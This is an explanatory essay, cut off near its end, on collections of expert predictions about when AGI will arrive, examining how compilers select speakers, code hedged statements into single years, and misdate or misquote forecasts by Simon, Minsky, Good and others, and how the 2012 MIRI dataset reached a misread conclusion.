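# Collections of expert statements on when AGI will arrive: who is counted, how vague predictions are coded, and what selection does to the result

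## What a collection of AGI predictions is and what its compiler decides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers, executives and writers have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s. A quote collection is a list, table or dataset of individual people's public statements about when AGI, or something like it, will exist. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including surveys.

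Some people cite collections of AGI predictions to show that AGI is close, and others cite them to show that experts have always thought it was close. Both uses depend on how the compiler found the statements, chose among them and converted their wording into years. Readers rarely see this work.

### Four sources of opinion

Opinions about AGI timelines, the dates when people expect AGI to arrive, come from volunteered public statements, surveys, forecasting platforms and written models. A quote collection draws on the volunteered statements.

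The predictions in these collections are whatever people chose to say in an interview, book, talk or post, and that choice can skew a collection toward early dates. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Ten people each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so anyone who later searches the books for predictions will find only the early ones.

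Surveyors start from a list of people and ask them all the same question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents don't need anything exciting to say to be counted in a survey, but the form of the question still affects their answers. The 50% point came out 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

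On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, members post probabilities on a question with written conditions and can revise their forecasts at any time. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the Metaculus forecast of December 2024 as a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the forecast as about 2033 by early 2026. The written conditions include robotic abilities, yet 80,000 Hours thinks a system could meet all of them and still fail at most remote jobs.

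Written models derive a date from stated assumptions. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, projects when developers will have the amount of computing power that brain-based estimates require. Sarma and colleagues give its median as around 2050, while Epoch AI, a research institute, gives it as 2052. A model's output may also differ from its builder's opinion. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, put his own median for AGI a year and a half earlier than the model's.

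Older overviews categorize predictions a little differently. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, complete as of April 2017, has headings for surveys, public statements and written analyses, but none for platforms.

### From interview to table row

Suppose that in October 2023 a journalist asks Anna Lindqvist, an invented professor, whether machines could be doing most office work by 2035 if investment keeps growing. She says it could happen as early as 2035 if the funding lasts, but she wouldn't be surprised if it took until the 2050s. The magazine prints the interview in February 2024 under an editor's headline, "Human-level AI by 2035, says professor". Some months later, a compiler who has seen the headline adds a row to a collection of AGI predictions: Lindqvist, AGI, 2035, prediction made in 2024.

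The journalist chose the year 2035. If he had asked about 2045, Lindqvist would have agreed even more readily, and the row would contain 2045. The collection described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the same problem with real predictions. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 will say yes when asked about 2060, and 2060 goes into the data. The editor also removed Lindqvist's hedge by dropping the 2050s and turning "could" into a flat forecast. Office work became human-level AI in the headline and AGI in the table. Finally, the compiler recorded the year her statement was printed as the year she made it.

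Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI", but others have also changed his wording. Fast Company (2024) called it "superintelligence" and "strong AI", presenting the latter as his own phrase, though it kept the "could". Glenn Lockwood's online list of predictions records Amodei as stating in late 2024 that he "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei restates his earlier view without saying what he expects: powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and it could also be "considerably further out".

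Compilers can also misdate when a prediction was made. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. The entry *I. J. Good* in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue of 37 forecasts, dates the prediction to 1965, 35 years ahead of its target. But a note in Good's paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, traces the text to talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and a first draft of April 1963. A two-year error matters little in a forecast spanning 35 years, but it matters more for the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents answered in October 2023 and whose journal article came out in October 2025. Filing that survey under its publication year makes the opinions look two years more recent than they are, and answers to the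 same question had shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone.

### What a year in a prediction stands for

Most people who have thought about when AGI will arrive have a spread of chances over many years in mind, not a single year. Statisticians call this spread a probability distribution. Suppose another invented forecaster writes hers down at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI first arrives in it | Chance per year | Chance that AGI exists by its end |
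|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3% | 50% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 1% | 70% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | about 0.4% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – | – |

Her median date is 2040, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist. The single years she considers most likely (the mode) are earlier, 2031 to 2035. She has no average date, because part of her 15% is assigned to "never", which has no year to average. She can honestly tell one journalist that AGI could be here by 2030, another that the early 2030s are the likeliest time, a third that the odds are even by 2040, and a fourth that it will probably exist by 2060. A compiler who reads all four interviews may record four predictions spanning thirty years, even though they all come from the same forecast.

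Confusing a forecaster's most likely year (the mode) with their median is a current problem with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The anonymous catalogue's entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo et al. (AI 2027)*, reads "Predicted arrival 2027". According to AI Futures Project, 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, but their medians for AGI at the time were 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland). When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the date had slipped, several compared the old mode with a newer figure based on medians.

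Small words matter a lot here, as we can see by testing four sentences on the forecaster above. All four might end up as "2035" in a table.

- "AGI will arrive in 2035" picks out one year, to which she gives 5%. People who talk this way usually mean "around 2035", which is closer to a median.
- "AGI will arrive by 2035" covers everything up to the end of that year, 35% for her. It sets a latest date only, and a person who expects AGI in 2028 can say it sincerely.
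- "AGI will not arrive before 2035" is a reverse prediction, and she gives it 70%. Someone who expects AGI in 2036 can say it, and so can someone who expects it never.
- "AGI could arrive as early as 2035" commits the speaker to very little, only that the chance by then is worth mentioning. Her median could be 2070.

AI Impacts tries to separate predictions that AI will arrive by a given year from predictions that it won't by using two codes. The first, minPY, is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to have arrived. The second, maxIY, is the latest year by which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not to have arrived. Compilers who record only one date tend to leave out the negative predictions. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human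 in conversation, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him. AI Impacts found that an early version of the MIRI collection listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

### Six events in one column

The thing that people predict has changed its name several times, and its content with it.

- An ultraintelligent machine, in the words of Good, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man".
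- Human-level AI is a machine about as able as a person, with the choice of person and of abilities left open.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, for Grace and colleagues, when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- AGI has roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, or, as Sarma and colleagues use the term, does most economically valuable work at or above human level.
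- "Powerful AI", as Amodei defines it, is among other things smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence, in most uses by a wide margin and in nearly every field.

A compiler who puts all six in one column treats them as one event, but the survey respondents did not. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and thirty years after. The median answers were 10% and 60%, so the respondents thought HLMI and superintelligence could easily be decades apart.

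Two descriptions of what looks like the same event can produce very different dates. Other respondents in the survey answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their even-odds date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Occupations are arguably just bundles of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. It may come from the wording, or from the questions about particular jobs that preceded the one about full automation.

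Definitions also change when others report a survey's results. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues present this survey's figures with the phrase "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That phrase is the definition of HLMI from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it is a much lower standard. 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply" where the survey question used "and".

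### The decisions, in order

1. The compiler first has to decide where to search. For the MIRI collection, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter went systematically through the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 had a usable timeline, as Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala report in *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012). A compiler who works from news searches will mostly find the people whom journalists like to ring up.

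2. Then comes the question of who is an expert. AI Impacts sorted speakers into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and "other", admittedly "as best we could". The choice can matter more than anything else on this list. 80,000 Hours gives the year by which different groups saw a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for company leaders, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term political questions. (Some of that spread comes from different definitions, and the superforecasters answered in 2022.) Knowing the most about the technology doesn't make a group neutral, since people who expect fast progress are likelier to join the field. AI Impacts suspects that this makes predictions too early "by roughly decades".

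3. What counts as AGI? Boys Who Cried AI covers AGI, superintelligence, the technological singularity and the collapse of large parts of the labour market. Armstrong, who set out his coding rules in *AI timeline prediction data*, took dates for partial AI and for superintelligent AI as they stood. His defence was that the list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers, which is reasonable for an average and no help at all with a single row.

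4. The compiler can make one entry per person or one per statement. With one per statement, talkative people count many times over: AI Futures Project lists fifteen dated AGI medians for Kokotajlo between 2018 and January 2026, ranging from 2070 down to 2027. AI Impacts dropped predictions that the same individual had made within ten years of each other, and took out survey results that had got in as if they were one person's view. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* goes the other way. The non-experts in a single 2017 survey appear there in one row for their 10% date, 2026, and in another for their 90% date, 2060.

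5. Next, the date. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and had to judge case by case whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end-date. If a compiler reads it as a range, "within 100 years" and "in about 100 years" land fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, guessed that a self-improving AI would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The catalogue's entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* has 2010. The midpoint rule gives 2012 for the full range and 2009 for the narrower guess.

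6. Confidence is the easiest thing to leave out. Good's "more probable than not" could mean 51%. His catalogue entry does quote those words, but it has no field for a probability, so anyone who copies or averages only the dates gets a bare 2000. The alternatives are to copy down a percentage where the speaker gave one, or to record only which side of even odds a statement falls on.

7. The last decision is when to update, and whether to leave a trail. AI Impacts kept its deleted entries on a separate sheet, most with a reason attached. Without something like that, readers are stuck. Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner, stands at 2028 to 2053 in PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a campaign group's list, and at 2028–2030 in a table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). He may have changed his mind, or one of the compilers may have slipped. The source column for the narrower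 range says "Various statements (2025)".

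## The founders' predictions of 1957 to 1970, checked against their sources

Lists of failed AI forecasts tend to open with the same few sentences from the 1950s and 1960s. Most are by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and they are usually quoted without context. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals and read them in context, along with several histories of AI. He did this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to expect today's forecasts to be too early too.

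His impression was that the hype was real and peaked between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference where the field began, and 1973. But he also thought that people commonly exaggerate it, because some of the best-known quotations are misleading out of context and one may not be genuine. He calls his investigation incomplete and non-systematic.

### Simon, 1957 and 1960

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that the abilities of machines would grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Only this last prediction is about anything like AGI, and it has no date. Muehlhauser thinks the phrase "visible future" suggests the next few decades, especially next to the ten-year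 predictions.

Compilers have some excuse for treating the date of the chess prediction as a date for AGI. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who report that the young AI scientists of the time believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human intellectual behaviour. On that theory, if a computer became chess champion by 1967, general intelligence would soon follow. The theory was wrong, since the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. In any case, a compiler who writes "AGI, 1967" next to Simon's name is adding a date that Simon didn't give for AGI.

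Simon's sentence of 1960 does have a date. Within twenty years, he wrote, machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". (In *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, it stands under 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.)

The passage around Simon's famous sentence is about who will do which jobs. Simon starts from comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work at which they are relatively best. He expects firms to automate the tasks where machines have the largest edge over people and leave people the tasks where that edge is smallest. The famous sentence comes next and begins with "Technologically". In the sentence after it, which begins with "Economically", he lists the work that people will keep: jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on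 meeting face to face. He concludes that people will be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that does it.

Muehlhauser takes this to mean that Simon may not have had human-level machines in mind. The economics alone doesn't show that, because people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines beat them at every task. Suppose a machine can process 100 forms or dig 10 trenches in a day, and a person can process 5 forms or dig 2 trenches. The machine is twenty times better at forms but only five times better at trenches, so if there are too few machines to do everything, more gets done when the machines process forms and the person digs. Simon's list of human jobs is therefore compatible with the most ambitious reading of "any work".

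A better reason to doubt the ambitious reading is that Simon expected people in 1980 to still drive bulldozers, deal with customers and do much of the office work. That would be an odd forecast from someone who expected machines as intelligent as people. He also thought it would still pay to hire people for some tasks, so he wasn't predicting HLMI as modern surveys define it, where machines do every task better and more cheaply. His prediction still failed, since no machine in 1980 could do every kind of work a man can do. But it was a prediction about what engineers could build, and readers who see the sentence out of context can easily mistake it for a prediction that human work would end.

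### Minsky, 1961 and 1967

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was vague at first. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said in 1961, adding that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so "our lifetime" covered 55 years in his case, and "may" doesn't put the chance above one half. Minsky was also summarizing Simon's position, a year after Simon's "any work" sentence, as something that might happen within a lifetime.

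By 1967 Minsky sounded much surer. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" make the prediction less exact, but it was still wrong. Of all the quotations here, this is the best evidence that a leading founder expected something close to AGI far too soon. The online list that misdates Simon cuts the words between "Within a generation" and "the problem of creating" without marking the omission, and those words explain what Minsky meant by "solved".

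Some of his optimistic statements had no date. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

### Life magazine, 1970

The most quotable prediction of the period is also doubtful. On 20 November 1970, Life (1970) ran an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and billed it on the contents page as "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) reports that Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics,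 then begin to educate itself and become a genius within months. Darrach writes that he checked this with others in the field. Many thought it too optimistic and often said 15 years instead, but none doubted that the machine would come.

Minsky denied having made the three-to-eight-years statement. McCorduck, in her history of AI, reports that he wrote a long rebuttal disowning the quotations. Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history that Minsky "vehemently" denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter against the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

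There are other reasons to distrust Darrach. His article opens with him following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour. The robot inspects one room after another, finds a platform in the fourth, pushes a ramp against it, drives up and nudges a block off. But McCorduck quotes Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, as saying that his team was changing computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach thought Shakey could travel about the moon for months without any direction from earth, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

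He also misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He predicts in his own voice that a chess program will "master the masters" within four or five years, so the preference for short dates may have been his. The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had published in 1967. Minsky then expected the field to need up to a generation, but three years later he supposedly expected it to need eight years at most.

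None of this quite proves that Darrach invented the sentence. Raphael worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts, so Raphael could describe Darrach's methods but not what Minsky had told Darrach. Darrach got Turing's first name wrong, but he may still have recorded Minsky's sentence correctly. The people who complained about the article also had a motive to dispute it, because it had embarrassed them.

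A lot depends on when Minsky first objected. If he protested in 1970, before anyone could know how the prediction would turn out, that is much better evidence than a protest in 1997, when the last of the eight years was long past. Crevier places the protest right after publication, and McCorduck's account suggests the same, but the letter itself would settle what exactly Minsky disowned, and nobody seems to have it. Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still possessed a copy. The foundation has since changed its name, and the same question is still there in the version of the study on its present site, Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

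Minsky's later account of his own views also calls for some caution. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism", as in fellow founder John McCarthy's quip that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could find no source earlier than 1981 for Minsky endorsing the quip, and none earlier than 1977 for McCarthy using something like it. A range of up to four hundred years is also hard to reconcile with Minsky being "convinced" in 1967 that one generation would be enough.

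The quotation shouldn't count as Minsky's prediction. Perhaps he said something bold and Darrach sharpened it, which is roughly what "out of context" would mean, but there is no way to tell now. A careful compiler would either leave it out or enter it as Darrach's report with a note of the denial. In the Boys Who Cried AI catalogue, the entry *Marvin Minsky* has it as an interview, with 1978 as the predicted arrival. (Copying errors creep in even among careful people. In Muehlhauser's transcription the machine will "be able to educate itself", where Darrach wrote "begin to educate itself".)

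### Four dates from I. J. Good

Good published all of his predictions under his own name, so their authenticity is not in doubt, but they give four different years. The first is in Good (1959), a research report for IBM. The others are in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), in the paper on ultraintelligent machines usually dated 1965, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

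| Statement | What is to arrive | His timing | Year for a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful" artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it happens within 100 years | 1979 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | "My guess" is 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 |
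| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1994 |

Most of the change in Good's forecast in the last column, an increase of 22 years in the early 1960s and then a decrease of six, comes from the coding. Good had drafted the "1965" paper by April 1963, probably within a year or two of guessing 1978. The two statements are compatible because 1978 was his best guess, while 2000 was a date by which he thought the machine would probably exist. The real change came in 1970, when his best guess was 24 years ahead, compared with 16 years ahead in 1962.

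The 1959 figure is less optimistic than it looks. Twenty years multiplied or divided by 1½ gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 in the middle. But this range assumes that the event happens within a century, which Good called "odds on", meaning better than even. If he meant 60%, his overall chance for 1979 is half of that, or 30%. His overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on that assumption reaches about 83%. If his factor of 1½ marks one standard deviation, as a mathematician's plus-or-minus often does, that happens around 1989, which would make his median date ten years later than the one in the table. A slightly higher or lower reading of "odds on" would shift it again.

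The 1978 guess has a different problem. Good gave it as the date when "all this will come to pass", but it is unclear what "all this" covers. He had just described an American machine and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one, which might lead to world government. He presumably meant the earlier step, when machines begin to design better machines. He introduced the guess with "For what it is worth" and soon added that his expectations might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that it didn't. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, up from the $100 million he had suggested in 1959.

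The four statements are at least about nearly the same event. In 1959, Good thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would then be very short. He therefore expected a useful brain and an intelligence explosion to come close together, so a compiler can reasonably put both in one column.

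### The survey of 1972

Nobody surveyed the colleagues of Simon, Minsky and Good until 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked computer scientists working in or close to the field when computers would exhibit intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports 67 respondents, of whom 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, perhaps because a few skipped this question. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and Michie apparently didn't ask how confident they were.

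The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years. Grace points out that this is longer than the median in almost all the surveys held between then and 2015, when the usual median was thirty to forty years. It also fits badly with the Life article, in which Darrach reported two years earlier that AI researchers commonly said fifteen years. Only about a quarter of the answers in Michie's survey were twenty years or less. Darrach may have talked mainly to enthusiasts, or he may have misreported this too.

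Apart from Michie's survey, the MIRI collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed has only eleven predictions from before 1980. Michie's respondents outnumber these by nearly six to one, but a compiler who enters the survey as a single row counts them all together as one person. Grace noticed that the MIRI compilers had entered the survey twice, once under the names of Firschein and Coles.

Even so, most of Michie's respondents were too optimistic. In 2015 Grace could still write that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong, but by the end of 2022 the 59% who had said fifty years or less had been. Those who said fifty years were still far more patient than Minsky in 1967. By 1972, however, the respondents had seen sixteen years of AI research since Dartmouth, and by Muehlhauser's account most researchers were already beginning to realise how hard the problem was. We don't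 know what the same people would have answered in 1960.

### People who gave no date

The early papers are also little help in working out what researchers expected in 1960. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority contain nothing about how soon the field would reach human-level machines. He thinks most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but less motivated to write down their views. This would be the same publication bias as in AI Impacts' thought experiment with the ten books about 2050.

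A few doubters also spoke up, but their statements are hard to convert into a year. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth conference, raised the question of what to do if machines got smarter than people and started to take over. He called this a bridge "a long way in the future", if anyone ever had to cross it. He also suspected that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer from those that existed.

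John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, was on the 1961 panel with Minsky and McCarthy. McCarthy told him that his general picture of things was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" He would not give a date himself, because he did not know what was going to happen. A search of that discussion for forecasts will therefore find only Minsky's side of this exchange.

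In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that he expected people and computers to work as partners for a while before machines could do much serious thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would reach that point for military problems in 1980. Licklider said this would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Depending on which number a compiler uses, his date could be anywhere from 1975 to 2465.

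The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser had expected a poor argument but found the report largely correct. Dreyfus often writes that something is impossible for a digital computer, and makes clear only elsewhere that he means a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Someone coding his predictions from single sentences could therefore easily record them as "never" by mistake.

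Still, researchers who published no forecast may have been optimistic. McCarthy seems to have published no dated forecast in those years, but the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's. He looked for other pessimistic forecasts by early AI scientists and found none. The case for a sceptical majority therefore rests on Shannon, a few outsiders, and the plausible idea that doubters don't bother to write.

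Muehlhauser also asked himself which side he would have taken. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might very well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours, his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits that he can't know this, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

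### Three forecasts between 1971 and 1992

The collection that Muehlhauser used, a later version of the MIRI one, contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by extrapolating computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's power.

The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The money went into expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. As far as Muehlhauser can tell, people were excited about these systems and much less about human-level machines. He did find a 1982 article in Fortune that opens with the question of whether AI researchers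 were "on the threshold of a breakthrough", but most of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. At a panel in 1984, some senior researchers warned against inflated expectations, and the phrase "AI winter" comes from that discussion.

Part of the gap may only reflect how people searched. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts missing from the collection and suspects there are many more. He notes that its compilers often worked without the primary sources. He knew of no expert survey between Michie's and one from 2005.

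The claim that experts have always been too optimistic is therefore true of some experts at some times. Minsky was too optimistic in 1967, and so was Good every time he named a year. Simon was too, at least about what machines would be able to do, and McCarthy probably agreed with them. In 1972 more than half of Michie's respondents gave dates that have since passed. But to show that experts were always too optimistic, we would need evidence for the years in between. Muehlhauser counts five forecasts in the collection by the earliest AI scientists before 1971, then three by anyone in the next two decades. Nobody knows what most AI researchers expected in 1960 or 1985, because hardly anyone asked them.

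## The MIRI dataset of 2012 and its finding about experts

The quotations from Simon, Minsky and Good are few enough to check individually against their sources. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), instead turned 95 statements of this kind into numbers and looked for patterns. Their best-known conclusion, that experts predict the arrival of AI no differently from journalists and amateurs, came from a misread column in a spreadsheet, and researchers were still repeating it in 2025.

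### How the collection came about

The Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the statements, Sotala categorised them, and Armstrong gave each dated prediction a single year.

Their full list of 257 predictions includes much more than dates. *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's first write-up of August 2012, even includes the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. In *How We’re Predicting AI* he and Sotala sort the predictions into four types. Timelines predict when something will happen. Scenarios predict what will follow if something else happens first, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Plans describe a way to build AI, such as scanning a brain and simulating it. The fourth type covers general claims about the field, including proofs that AI is impossible.

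The analysis included only the 95 timelines, so it left out anyone who said "never". Armstrong noticed that this affects the early decades most. He writes that people then were very willing to declare AI impossible, while later sceptics tended to say "in a century or two", which does give a date. A graph of the dated predictions therefore makes the early writers, as a group, look more optimistic than they were.

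### From a sentence to one year

Hardly any of the 95 speakers had named a year and attached a 50% chance to it. Armstrong published the rules he used to get a "median" year out of the rest:

- If the speaker gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the speaker gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- If the source collected the opinions of several experts, he took the prediction of the median expert.
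- If the speaker predicted partial AI or superintelligent AI and gave no other estimate, he took that date without adjusting it.
- If the wording was unclear, as in "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and decided whether the speaker meant a range or an end-date.

He always chose either a year the speaker had named or the midpoint of a range. The examples below apply the rules to three sentences. The first two are real and the third is invented, and the results may not match the entries in the dataset.

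| Sentence | How the rules treat it | Year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 | Midpoint of the range, no adjustment for superhuman AI | 2017 | 24 |
| I. J. Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | Midpoint of 1972 to 1989 | 1980 | 21 |
| An invented speaker, 2000: "We will have human-level AI within thirty years" | Judgement: a range or an end-date | 2015 or 2030 | 15 or 30 |

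Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, never said that arrival by 2017 was as likely as not. His sentence would also be true if he privately expected 2028. Good's central guess was 1979, but the midpoint of his range is a year later because multiplying twenty years by 1½ moves the date further than dividing does. A coder could also enter 1979, since Good named twenty years. Either entry omits his condition that the machine arrives within a century.

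In his 2012 Singularity Summit talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong called the coding "a somewhat subjective process". When a listener asked whether he had separated the predictions by their definition of AGI, he said he hadn't, mainly because there was so little data, and that he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI". He also put a second copy of the data online without the years he had assigned, so that others could code the statements independently, and asked them to settle on their criteria before they started. AI Impacts later cut the 95 entries to 65 and did its own coding.

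One of the entries is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction, and by 2012 he no longer stood by it.

### What the numbers seemed to show

Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven lay beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well, since predictions so far apart can't all be right.

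Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each speaker had predicted AI would arrive. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). The rest of the two graphs also looked similar to them, so they concluded that the experts' knowledge added nothing to their predictions.

Armstrong ran no statistical test because, as he explained in the discussion under *AI timeline predictions*, with so little data and so many possible biases it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty". That is fair, but small samples also make a real difference easy to miss. With groups of 62 and 33, chance alone typically produces a gap of about ten percentage points in a share like this one, so these graphs might not have shown a real difference of ten or fifteen points between experts and everyone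 else.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. *How We're Predicting AI* notes an "uncanny similarity" between the graph of these failed predictions and the other two graphs. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from this that newer predictions might well have the same biases as the old ones.

I. J. Good in 1962 and a sober forecaster in 2010 could both say "sixteen years", but only Good's prediction would be on the list of failures, because its date had passed by 2012. The comparison shows that people were guessing similar distances, not that the later guesses are wrong, as Armstrong himself wrote in August 2012. He and Sotala compared experts with non-experts only on how far ahead they had guessed, because the accuracy of predictions still open couldn't be compared before AI arrived.

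### The Maes-Garreau law

The collection could also be used to test the Maes-Garreau law. In the law's strict form, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at about the latest date at which they can still expect to be alive. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, proposed it in 2007, based on an old joke that futurists all expect to be rescued from death at the last minute. He named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

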